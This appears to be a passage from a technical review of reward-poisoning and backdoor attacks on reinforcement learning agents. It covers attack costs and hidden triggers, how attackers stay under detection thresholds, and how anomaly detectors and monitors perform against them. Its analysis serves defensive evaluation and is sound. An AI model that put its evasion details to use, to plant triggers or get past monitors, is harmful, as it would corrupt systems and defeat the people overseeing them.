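An attacker who doesn't interfere with the target actions needs to intervene only when the victim takes a different action. A victim that learns quickly soon settles on the target policy, after which the attacker rarely needs to intervene.

The relevant measure of learning speed is regret, the reward a learner loses over $T$ steps compared with following the best policy from the start. In the poisoned environment, the best policy is the attacker's target. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the expected number of steps at which the victim departs from it is at most

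$$K = \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] + 2\,\|V\|_\infty\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest of the shares $\mu_{s,a}$, and $\|V\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any state under the target policy, measured relative to that policy's average reward. The expected total change in reward is at most $K\max\chi$. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's algorithm, but the algorithm's regret must grow more slowly than $T$.

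In the supplier example, $V$ is zero and $K$ is the regret divided by 0.5. A controller with a regret of 50 chooses A 100 times, and the attacker changes its rewards by 250 in total. A slower learner with a regret of 500 chooses A 1,000 times, which raises the total change to 2,500. If a controller picks a supplier at random on 10% of days forever, the attacker has to corrupt 5% of all steps for as long as it wants to keep control. A defender could force the attacker to change rewards more by choosing a slow learner, but would also lose profit when there is no attack.

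A larger margin also lowers the total. With a regret of 50 and a margin of 2, the controller chooses A only 25 times, so the total falls from 250 to 100 even though each change rises from 2.5 to 4.

Jun and colleagues showed that the attacker can learn the rewards while the victim trains. They attacked UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to each action's average reward and gives larger bonuses to actions it has tried less often. The attacker sees each action and its true reward, and knows the noise level $\sigma$ but not the averages. Each time the victim chooses a non-target action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that action's reported average below a cautious estimate of the target's. With high probability, UCB then chooses each non-target action at most

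$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\ln T$$

times, where $\Delta_0$ is an extra margin that the attacker sets. With $\sigma$ and $\Delta_0$ both equal to 1, that is at most 126 times in a million steps.

### Learning the environment from a succession of victims

A single training run may end before the attacker has learned enough about a larger environment. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies $L$ learners that train one after another, each for $T$ steps on the same task, such as virtual assistants adapting to similar users. The attacker sees the learners' states, actions and true rewards, but does not initially know the environment or the learning algorithms.

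For the first learners, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen with equal probability. No action is then better than any other, but a learner can determine this only by trying them all, so it explores the whole environment for the attacker.

An accurate learner explores more. Suppose a learner comes within $\alpha$ of the best possible return with 99.9% probability (here $\alpha$ is a learning error, not the earlier overlap), and every policy that uses a certain action spends at least half its time in the state concerned. With 90% probability, the learner then tries that action at least about 60 times if $\alpha$ is 0.01 and 6,000 times if it is 0.001. The accurate learner also departs from the target policy less often once the real attack begins. Rakhsha and colleagues describe this as the learner's efficiency backfiring.

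When the attacker has enough data, it works out which environments are consistent with them and lowers the non-target rewards by enough to succeed in all of these. The average cost per step over all learners is then, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,c + \bigl(\max\Delta^* + \lambda + m\bigr)\frac{n(T)}{T}$$

The first term is the cost of exploration, which uses $k_0$ learners at a cost of $c$ per step. In the second term, $\Delta^*$ is the change that an attacker with full knowledge would make, $m$ is the excess that the attacker accepts, $\lambda$ is a penalty for each departure from the target policy, and $n(T)$ is a limit on the number of departures per learner. Since $k_0$ grows only as the logarithm of $L$, both terms shrink to zero as $L$ and $T$ grow. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every policy can reach every state, and that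 each learner is accurate enough.

The exploration is more conspicuous than its average cost suggests. If the attacker used 20 of 1,000 learners for it, all the coin flips would go to those 20, who would see nothing else. In the warehouse example, an owner whose daily profits were all 0 or 1 would investigate within days.

Exploration can also take very long. Suppose there are four states, two actions and 1,000 learners, the discount factor is 0.9, and rewards span a range of 1 with noise of a similar size. With $p$ at 0.05 (the theorem's guarantee fails with probability at most $4p$) and $m$ at 0.5, the paper's stopping rule requires at least 64 million visits to each state-action pair. At a discount factor of 0.5, the main term in the rule requires about 62,500. A real attacker might succeed with much less data, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

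An attacker that has already watched other learners in normal operation can skip exploration, and the interactions it learned from do not expose it to detection. The excess in its reward changes then shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of visits to the least-visited state-action pair.

### Poisoning deep reinforcement learning

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes attacks that, unlike the calculations above, don't need a finite list of states. The attacker doesn't know the victim's algorithm or the environment's rules, and stores no training data. It generates a random policy and uses it in one of two ways. In the evasion attack, it lowers the reward whenever the victim's action is close to the one the random policy would choose, so the victim learns to avoid an arbitrary set of actions, some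 of which it needs. In the inducing attack, it lowers the reward for all other actions, so the victim learns to imitate the random policy.

The attack should again need few corrupted steps, because an efficient learner soon avoids the penalized actions. Xu and colleagues assume that, with probability at least $1-p$, the victim departs from the best policy in the poisoned environment on at most a fraction $\delta$ of steps. If the penalty is large enough and the actions are discrete, the expected share of corrupted steps is at most $(1-p)\delta + p$, which is about 3% when $\delta$ is 2% and $p$ is 1%. Nobody has proved that the deep algorithms they attacked satisfy this assumption, so the evidence for those algorithms is experimental.

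They tested two variants of DQN on four classic control tasks, and DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on four simulated robots. Training took 80,000 to 120,000 steps on the control tasks and 600,000 on the robots. The attacks usually worked, but they failed in some cases, such as against one of the DQN variants on a moon-landing task. The table gives results for Hopper, a one-legged robot, where 1% of training is 6,000 steps. Each score is for the best policy the victim found during training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, TD3 scored 3,502 and SAC 3,496.

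| Corrupted steps | TD3, random times | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing | SAC, random times | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 |

The evasion attack destroyed TD3's performance by attacking 1% of steps and SAC's by attacking 2%. Changing rewards at random times had little effect because it affects good and bad actions alike. Flipping the sign of the reward also failed with a 1% budget, and TD3 still scored 3,157, because that attack only works if it is applied at every step. A larger budget didn't always make the inducing attack more effective, but ten runs are too few to tell whether this was chance.

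In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023), the attacker tries to make the victim learn a particular policy. The attacker subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the distance between the victim's action and the target action. Under a similar assumption about the learner, the total change to the rewards is at most $(\delta+p)\,T\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest penalty.

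On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, a DQN variant departed from a random target policy at 68% of steps without an attack and at 2% with one. The attacker subtracted 5 from the reward at those 2% of steps, so the average change was 0.10 per step. The attack was less successful on Walker2d, a two-legged robot trained with SAC. With a skilled policy as the target, the agent's average distance from the target fell only from 0.54 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change in reward was 9.0 per step, which is more than the gap between the worst and best policies' average rewards on that task, which Xu and colleagues put at 5 per step.

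These distances don't measure lost performance. Some of the target policies were as good as any the researchers could train, so a victim that followed them would still score well. An attacker might want this if the policy has a flaw that the score doesn't capture, such as unsafe behavior, which an operator who watched only the score wouldn't notice.

An attack can keep affecting the victim after the attacker's budget runs out. When Xu and Singh stopped the attack partway through training, the victims mostly kept taking the target actions for a long time. They seldom tried other actions, so they collected few of the true rewards that could have corrected them.

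### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a pattern, such as a patch in the corner of an image, that makes the victim take the attacker's chosen action. During training, the attacker adds the pattern to a few observations and rewards that action when the pattern is present. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) reported in *TrojDRL* that poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training data, or 250 steps in a million, could be enough.

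So few steps can be enough because the trigger pattern never appears in clean data, which means the victim has no true experience that contradicts the false rewards. To change behavior in ordinary states, an attacker would have to outweigh the true rewards there. The victim also performs normally until the trigger appears, so its score shows no sign of the attack.

A defender who inspected 1,000 random steps would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one step from that 0.025%, and would still have to recognize the pattern.

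### Whether a small budget keeps the attacker hidden

Rakhsha and colleagues and Xu and colleagues limit their attackers' budgets for stealth, but neither group bases the limit on what a monitor could detect. In the deep-learning experiments, the attacker changed few rewards, but by very large amounts. On Hopper, each change was 25, while the best and worst policies differ by only about 4 in average reward per step. Across the eight tasks, the changes were 3 to 7 times the difference between the best and worst policies.

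On MountainCar, where the victim has to drive a weak car up a hill, every step normally has a reward of −1. A corrupted step has a reward of −3.5, which never occurs otherwise. A monitor that knows the task's rules can detect the attack from a single impossible reward or transition.

An attack that corrupts few steps also leaves a lot of evidence when rewards are noisy. In the supplier example, each time the attacker subtracts 2.5 from a profit with a standard deviation of 1, a monitor that knows A's true average gains about 3.1 nats of evidence. At one false alarm per million steps, the monitor's threshold is 13.8 nats, which it reaches after about five corrupted profits. The attacker corrupts 100 profits, which is only 1% of all steps but produces more than 300 nats of evidence.

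A larger margin reduces the total but can't make it small. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any learner that does well on all bandit problems of a given kind must keep trying a worse action. For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1, it does so at least about $2\ln T/\epsilon^2$ times if the action is worse by $\epsilon$. If $g$ is the true gap between the suppliers, each corrupted reward gives away $(g+\epsilon)^2/2$ nats, so the total is at least about

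$$\left(\frac{g+\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln T$$

This is always more than $\ln T$, which is roughly the threshold for one false alarm in $T$ steps. The victim must see enough bad results from A to give up on it, and a well-informed monitor can tell from the same results that something is wrong. An attacker who subtracts a constant can therefore expect to stay hidden only if the monitor doesn't know what A's profits should be.

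### A learner that tests its own rewards

A new learner has no record of normal rewards, but it can check whether the rewards from each action are consistent over time. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, developed such a test. After each reward, the learner calculates a range around the action's average so far, with half-width

$$\beta(n) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3\delta}}$$

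where $n$ is the number of rewards from that action and $N$ is the number of actions. Without an attack, all these ranges contain the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner raises the alarm if the ranges for some action have no point in common, so the chance of any false alarm during training is at most $\delta$.

The test catches attackers who start too late. In the supplier example, with $\delta$ at 5%, the range around A's first profit extends 3.1 in each direction. If the first profit is 12, the average can't fall far below 8.9 in the long run without an alarm, but the attacker needs to bring it below B's average of 8. Wang and colleagues proved that in such a case, the total change an undetected attacker makes must grow at least in proportion to the number of times UCB chooses the target, once that number is large enough. A similar result holds for a learner that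 mostly chooses the action with the best average and explores at random less and less often.

Whether an attack can succeed therefore depends partly on luck. A's first profit is high enough to block the attack only about 13% of the time when the true gap is 2, but about 97% of the time when the gap is 5. In the remaining cases, an attack given by Wang and colleagues succeeds while staying within the test's limits. They also constructed learners, especially ones that choose actions at random, against which a stealthy attack almost always works.

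They assume that no one can control the first reward. An attacker who already knows that the gap is about 2, from recordings of earlier training or knowledge of the suppliers' prices, could instead subtract 2.5 from every profit made with A, starting with the first. The false profits would then be as consistent as the true ones. Because the test checks for inconsistency, the learner's chance of raising an alarm would still be at most 5%. Jun and colleagues' attack can't do this because it needs some true rewards to calculate how much to subtract.

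## How well detectors perform in experiments

In practice, defenders rarely know the true distribution of normal data, and they usually don't know which attack to expect. Most practical detectors therefore fit a model to data from clean interactions, use it to score how abnormal each new step looks, and combine the scores over time. They raise an alarm when the combined score passes a threshold that clean data seldom reach.

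*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. For each trained policy, it uses 30 clean episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to learn how scores normally change during an episode, 20 to set thresholds and 20 for testing.

The detector they recommend, ACTI-Forward, learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The raw score $i_t$ is high when the observed next state is unlikely under the prediction. The detector compares it with the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of clean scores at the same time step:

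$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

It then averages $z$ over the last 20 steps. Because of the absolute value, unusually predictable data also count as abnormal, which might have exposed the illusory attack on HalfCheetah.

### How much clean data a detector needs

Suppose a detector estimates the normal mean from $n$ independent clean readings and compares it with the average of $m$ readings under attack. With noise of variance 1 and a 5% chance of each kind of error, the smallest shift it can find is

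$$d = 3.29\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

However long an attack lasts, a detector with $n$ clean readings cannot reliably find a shift smaller than $3.29/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.33 for 100 clean readings and 0.033 for 10,000. With 2,160 clean readings, it needs another 2,160 under attack to find a shift of 0.1, twice as many as it would need if the true mean were known.

Steps from the same episode are not independent, so each one adds less information than an independent step would. With thirty episodes of 1,000 steps, the smallest shift a detector could find would be 0.02 if all the steps were independent, but 0.6 if the noise came entirely from differences between episodes.

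Setting the threshold also requires clean data. If a detector raises an alarm only when an episode's highest score exceeds that of every one of $n$ clean episodes, a new clean episode has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of triggering it. With 20 clean episodes, the lowest false-alarm rate the defender can guarantee this way is 4.8% per episode. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% requires 999 clean episodes. The guarantee also requires the new episodes to come from the same conditions as the old ones.

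### Prediction errors of a learned model

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced early benchmarks for detecting changes in an environment's dynamics, along with a detector that monitors a recurrent network's prediction errors. In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM, which trains several networks on resampled clean data. Each network predicts possible next states, and PEDM scores the observed state by its distance from the closest prediction.

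Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal step higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows some of Mittag and colleagues' results. ACTI also predicts each state from the one after it, but this gave no clear benefit over ACTI-Forward. DEXTER, from *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), looks for unusual patterns in short stretches of each sensor's readings.

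| Detector | What it scores | Acrobot | Humanoid | Breakout | Mean of six environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | One observation | 0.645 | 0.959 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| CUSUM on raw readings | Lasting shifts in each reading | 0.597 | 0.877 | 0.585 | 0.740 |
| DEXTER | Short stretches of readings | 0.832 | 0.958 | 0.838 | 0.905 |
| PEDM | Prediction error | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.805 | 0.917 |
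| ACTI | Likelihood of each transition, averaged over 20 steps | 0.951 | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.958 |

Much of ACTI's advantage came from averaging its scores over time. At a moderate fault severity, averaging over 20 steps raised its AUROC by 0.040 compared with using each score alone. But accumulation helps only if the underlying score is informative. Accumulating raw readings with CUSUM did worse than a test of single observations.

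ACTI still raises many false alarms despite its AUROC of 0.958. When Mittag and colleagues set its threshold to catch 95% of abnormal steps, the detector also flagged 12.8% of normal steps, or about 128 false alarms in a clean 1,000-step episode.

The abnormal steps behind these averages came from faults, not from an attacker trying to hide. The faults were noisy readings, readings that dropped to zero, a sudden shift in all the readings, and a stuck actuator. The researchers added the first three to finished recordings, so the policy never reacted to them. Perfect illusory attacks would produce normal prediction errors, so any detector that relies on those errors would miss them.

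### Tests on single observations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation is from the average clean one, allowing for how much each reading normally varies and how the readings move together:

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the clean observations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. The distance ignores the order of observations. If an attacker shuffled a clean recording, every observation would keep its score, even though a robot's leg might appear to jump between positions. Observations would also keep their scores if the attacker showed them to the victim a few steps late. Mittag and colleagues tried such delays, but left them out of the averages because in four environments a longer delay could change the data less than a shorter one.

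*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests its attack, AAT, against two detectors. EPS-AD measures how far a state is from natural ones, and LR is based on how an input affects different layers of a neural network. Across three Atari games, EPS-AD flagged 43% to 47% of AAT's states, and LR flagged 35% to 42%. The two detectors flagged 77% to 87% of the states altered by the standard gradient attack.

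The paper concludes that AAT evades detection effectively, but it doesn't report how often the detectors flagged clean states. Suppose EPS-AD flags 45% of attacked states and a monitor adds up the evidence from its verdicts, treating them as independent. If the detector flags 5% of clean states, each attacked step gives the monitor an average of 0.69 nats of evidence. At one false alarm per million steps, the simple delay formula gives detection after about 20 steps. If the detector flags 40% of clean states, the evidence falls to 0.005 nats per step and the delay rises to about 2,700 steps, and the published detection rate is compatible with either case.

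### Triggered behavior, one step at a time

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) tries to detect hidden triggers while the victim is acting. The defender cannot see the victim's parameters but can run the victim in a clean environment. The defender records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps and uses them to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as its inputs become less like its training data. The detector uses this uncertainty as its score, since a triggered victim should take actions that are rare in the recordings.

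The model needs a complete episode to calculate the score, but the defender wants an answer immediately. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps seen so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes. It calculates the uncertainty for each combination and averages the middle half of the values. PolicyGuard performed best with more than 64 recorded endings.

PolicyGuard reached an average AUROC of 0.856 on three Atari games with a visual trigger and 0.859 on four two-player games where an opponent's movements were the trigger. Guo and Huang give a false-positive rate for only one recent attack, Q-Inception. Against this attack, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps in both games.

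STRIP, which tests single inputs, did better on the ordinary visual triggers, with an AUROC of 0.900. Its AUROC fell to 0.482 when the attacker hard-coded the malicious behavior as a separate program that takes over once it detects the trigger. STRIP examines the network's action probabilities, and a hard-coded attack bypasses the network. PolicyGuard uses only states and actions, and its AUROC against hard-coded attacks was 0.868 for visual triggers and 0.878 for movement triggers.

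Guo and Huang also prove that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than normal ones. But the proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the clean data in the model's internal representation, which a careful attacker would try to avoid.

Two attackers who knew how PolicyGuard works tried to evade it. In two of the two-player games, the attacker chose malicious actions that scored no higher on the detector's uncertainty measure than normal ones. The victim didn't learn the hidden behavior until the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data, and it then played worse even without the trigger. In Breakout, the attacker designed a visual trigger to minimize the detector's uncertainty. After the defender refitted its model, PolicyGuard still had an AUROC of 0.837.

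These results are encouraging, but both attackers optimized against one fitted model and were then tested against another that the defender fitted afterward. Guo and Huang suggest that the visual trigger was too specific to the first model to fool the second. An attacker who trained against many refitted copies might find a trigger that fooled most of them, but would need clean recordings to build the copies.

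### Attacks that the detector has not seen

PolicyGuard learns only from normal data. A detector that also learns from known attacks can be more sensitive to them, but may miss others. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) measured this gap for groups of scripted users gathering information from a web service. Each user made only three ordinary requests, but a group of up to 10,000 could map much of the service.

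The researchers fitted their detectors to normal traffic and two attack policies, then added five unseen attack policies to the tests. Some of these policies made requests more slowly, mixed in requests for popular pages, or hid the attackers among four times as many normal users. The researchers set thresholds using 299 separate clean runs, aiming for false alarms in at most 1% of runs.

| Detector | Known attack policies | Unseen attack policies | False alarms in 160 normal runs |
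|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 2 |
| CUSUM on a mixture of scores | 48.75% | 21.5% | 1 |

No false alarms in 160 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.9%.

The gap between known and unseen attacks follows from the likelihood ratio. Suppose a detector compares normal data $f_0$ with a known attack $f_1$, but the real attack produces data with distribution $g$. The average evidence per step is

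$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\right] = D(g\|f_0) - D(g\|f_1)$$

If the new attack resembles normal data more than it resembles the known attack, the average is negative, and more data strengthens the evidence that nothing is wrong. In the earlier Gaussian example, the average is negative for a detector tuned to a shift of 0.1 whenever the actual shift is below 0.05. CUSUM can still catch some of these attacks because its sum cannot fall below zero, so a short run of suspicious data can trigger an alarm.

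The first two detectors in the table also score the traffic differently, so accumulation doesn't explain the whole difference between them. Using CUSUM's own score, the researchers detected 21% of all attacks without accumulation and 36% with it, while false alarms rose from one to two.

This setting differs greatly from an attack on a trained policy. The users followed fixed scripts, no agent was learning or earning rewards, and the attackers wanted to collect information rather than cause bad decisions. The closest parallel is an attacker who probes a victim policy through many accounts before attacking it. The percentages therefore provide little evidence about attacks on a robot's sensors, but a detector fitted to known attacks on a robot could have the same blind spot.

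### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per episode sounds accurate. Over 10,000 clean episodes, however, it raises about 100 false alarms. If there are also ten attacked episodes and the detector catches nine, only 9 of 109 alarms are real. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of episodes are under attack, the detector catches a fraction $r$ of them, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

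$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

At the 3% false-alarm rate that Franzmeyer and colleagues allowed their detector, there would be about 300 false alarms. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 10, so almost half the alarms would be real if the detector still caught nine attacks.

The problem is worse for a detector that judges every step. Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on equal numbers of normal and triggered steps. At the rates they report for Q-Inception in Pong, 88% of alarms in such a set would be real. If a trigger instead affected four steps in one of 100 episodes, each 200 steps long, PolicyGuard would flag about three of those steps and about 2,000 normal ones.

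Requiring four flags in a row would reduce false alarms to about 2% of clean episodes if errors at successive steps were independent, but would catch only 32% of the triggers. Errors at neighboring steps are probably related, which would make false alarms more common.

Some of the remaining alarms would come from real faults. A stuck motor can cause the same prediction errors as an attacker who replaces the victim's actions, so an operator would have to investigate each alarm to find its cause.

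### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the attacker should know how the detector works and be able to adapt to it. Mittag and colleagues' experiments had no attacker, and the attacks in *SwarmReconGuard* didn't adapt to the detectors. PolicyGuard's adaptive attackers come closer to this standard, but a stricter test would let the attacker train against the detector's final version, or against the whole procedure that produces it.

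Detectors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, measured over whole episodes. Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds so that 5% of clean steps exceeded them. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise an alarm within 20 steps of any attack, on average, even though its alarms had nothing to do with the attack. A short detection delay is therefore meaningful only if the detector also rarely raises alarms in clean episodes.

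Attacked steps also have to be compared with clean steps from the same point in the episode. Prediction errors often grow toward the end, so a detector can appear to detect an attack that merely started late. Mittag and colleagues avoided this by comparing each abnormal episode, step by step, with a clean one that had the same random seed. In an earlier test of theirs, this method lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. They also trained ten policies per environment, because results from a single policy can mislead.

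Detection delay should be measured in steps so that operators can compare it with the time an attack needs to do harm. Guo and Huang's triggered agents usually needed at least seven bad actions in a row to fail in the Atari games and ten in the two-player games, so they tested PolicyGuard only on the first four steps after each trigger.

The average detection delay must include missed attacks, because otherwise a detector that catches only the most obvious attacks will appear fast. Tavakkoli and colleagues likewise included missed attacks when they measured how much information attackers had gathered by the time they were detected, using the final amount for each attack the detector missed. On average, attackers had seen 6.2% of the service's content with the likelihood-ratio detector and 4.9% with CUSUM.
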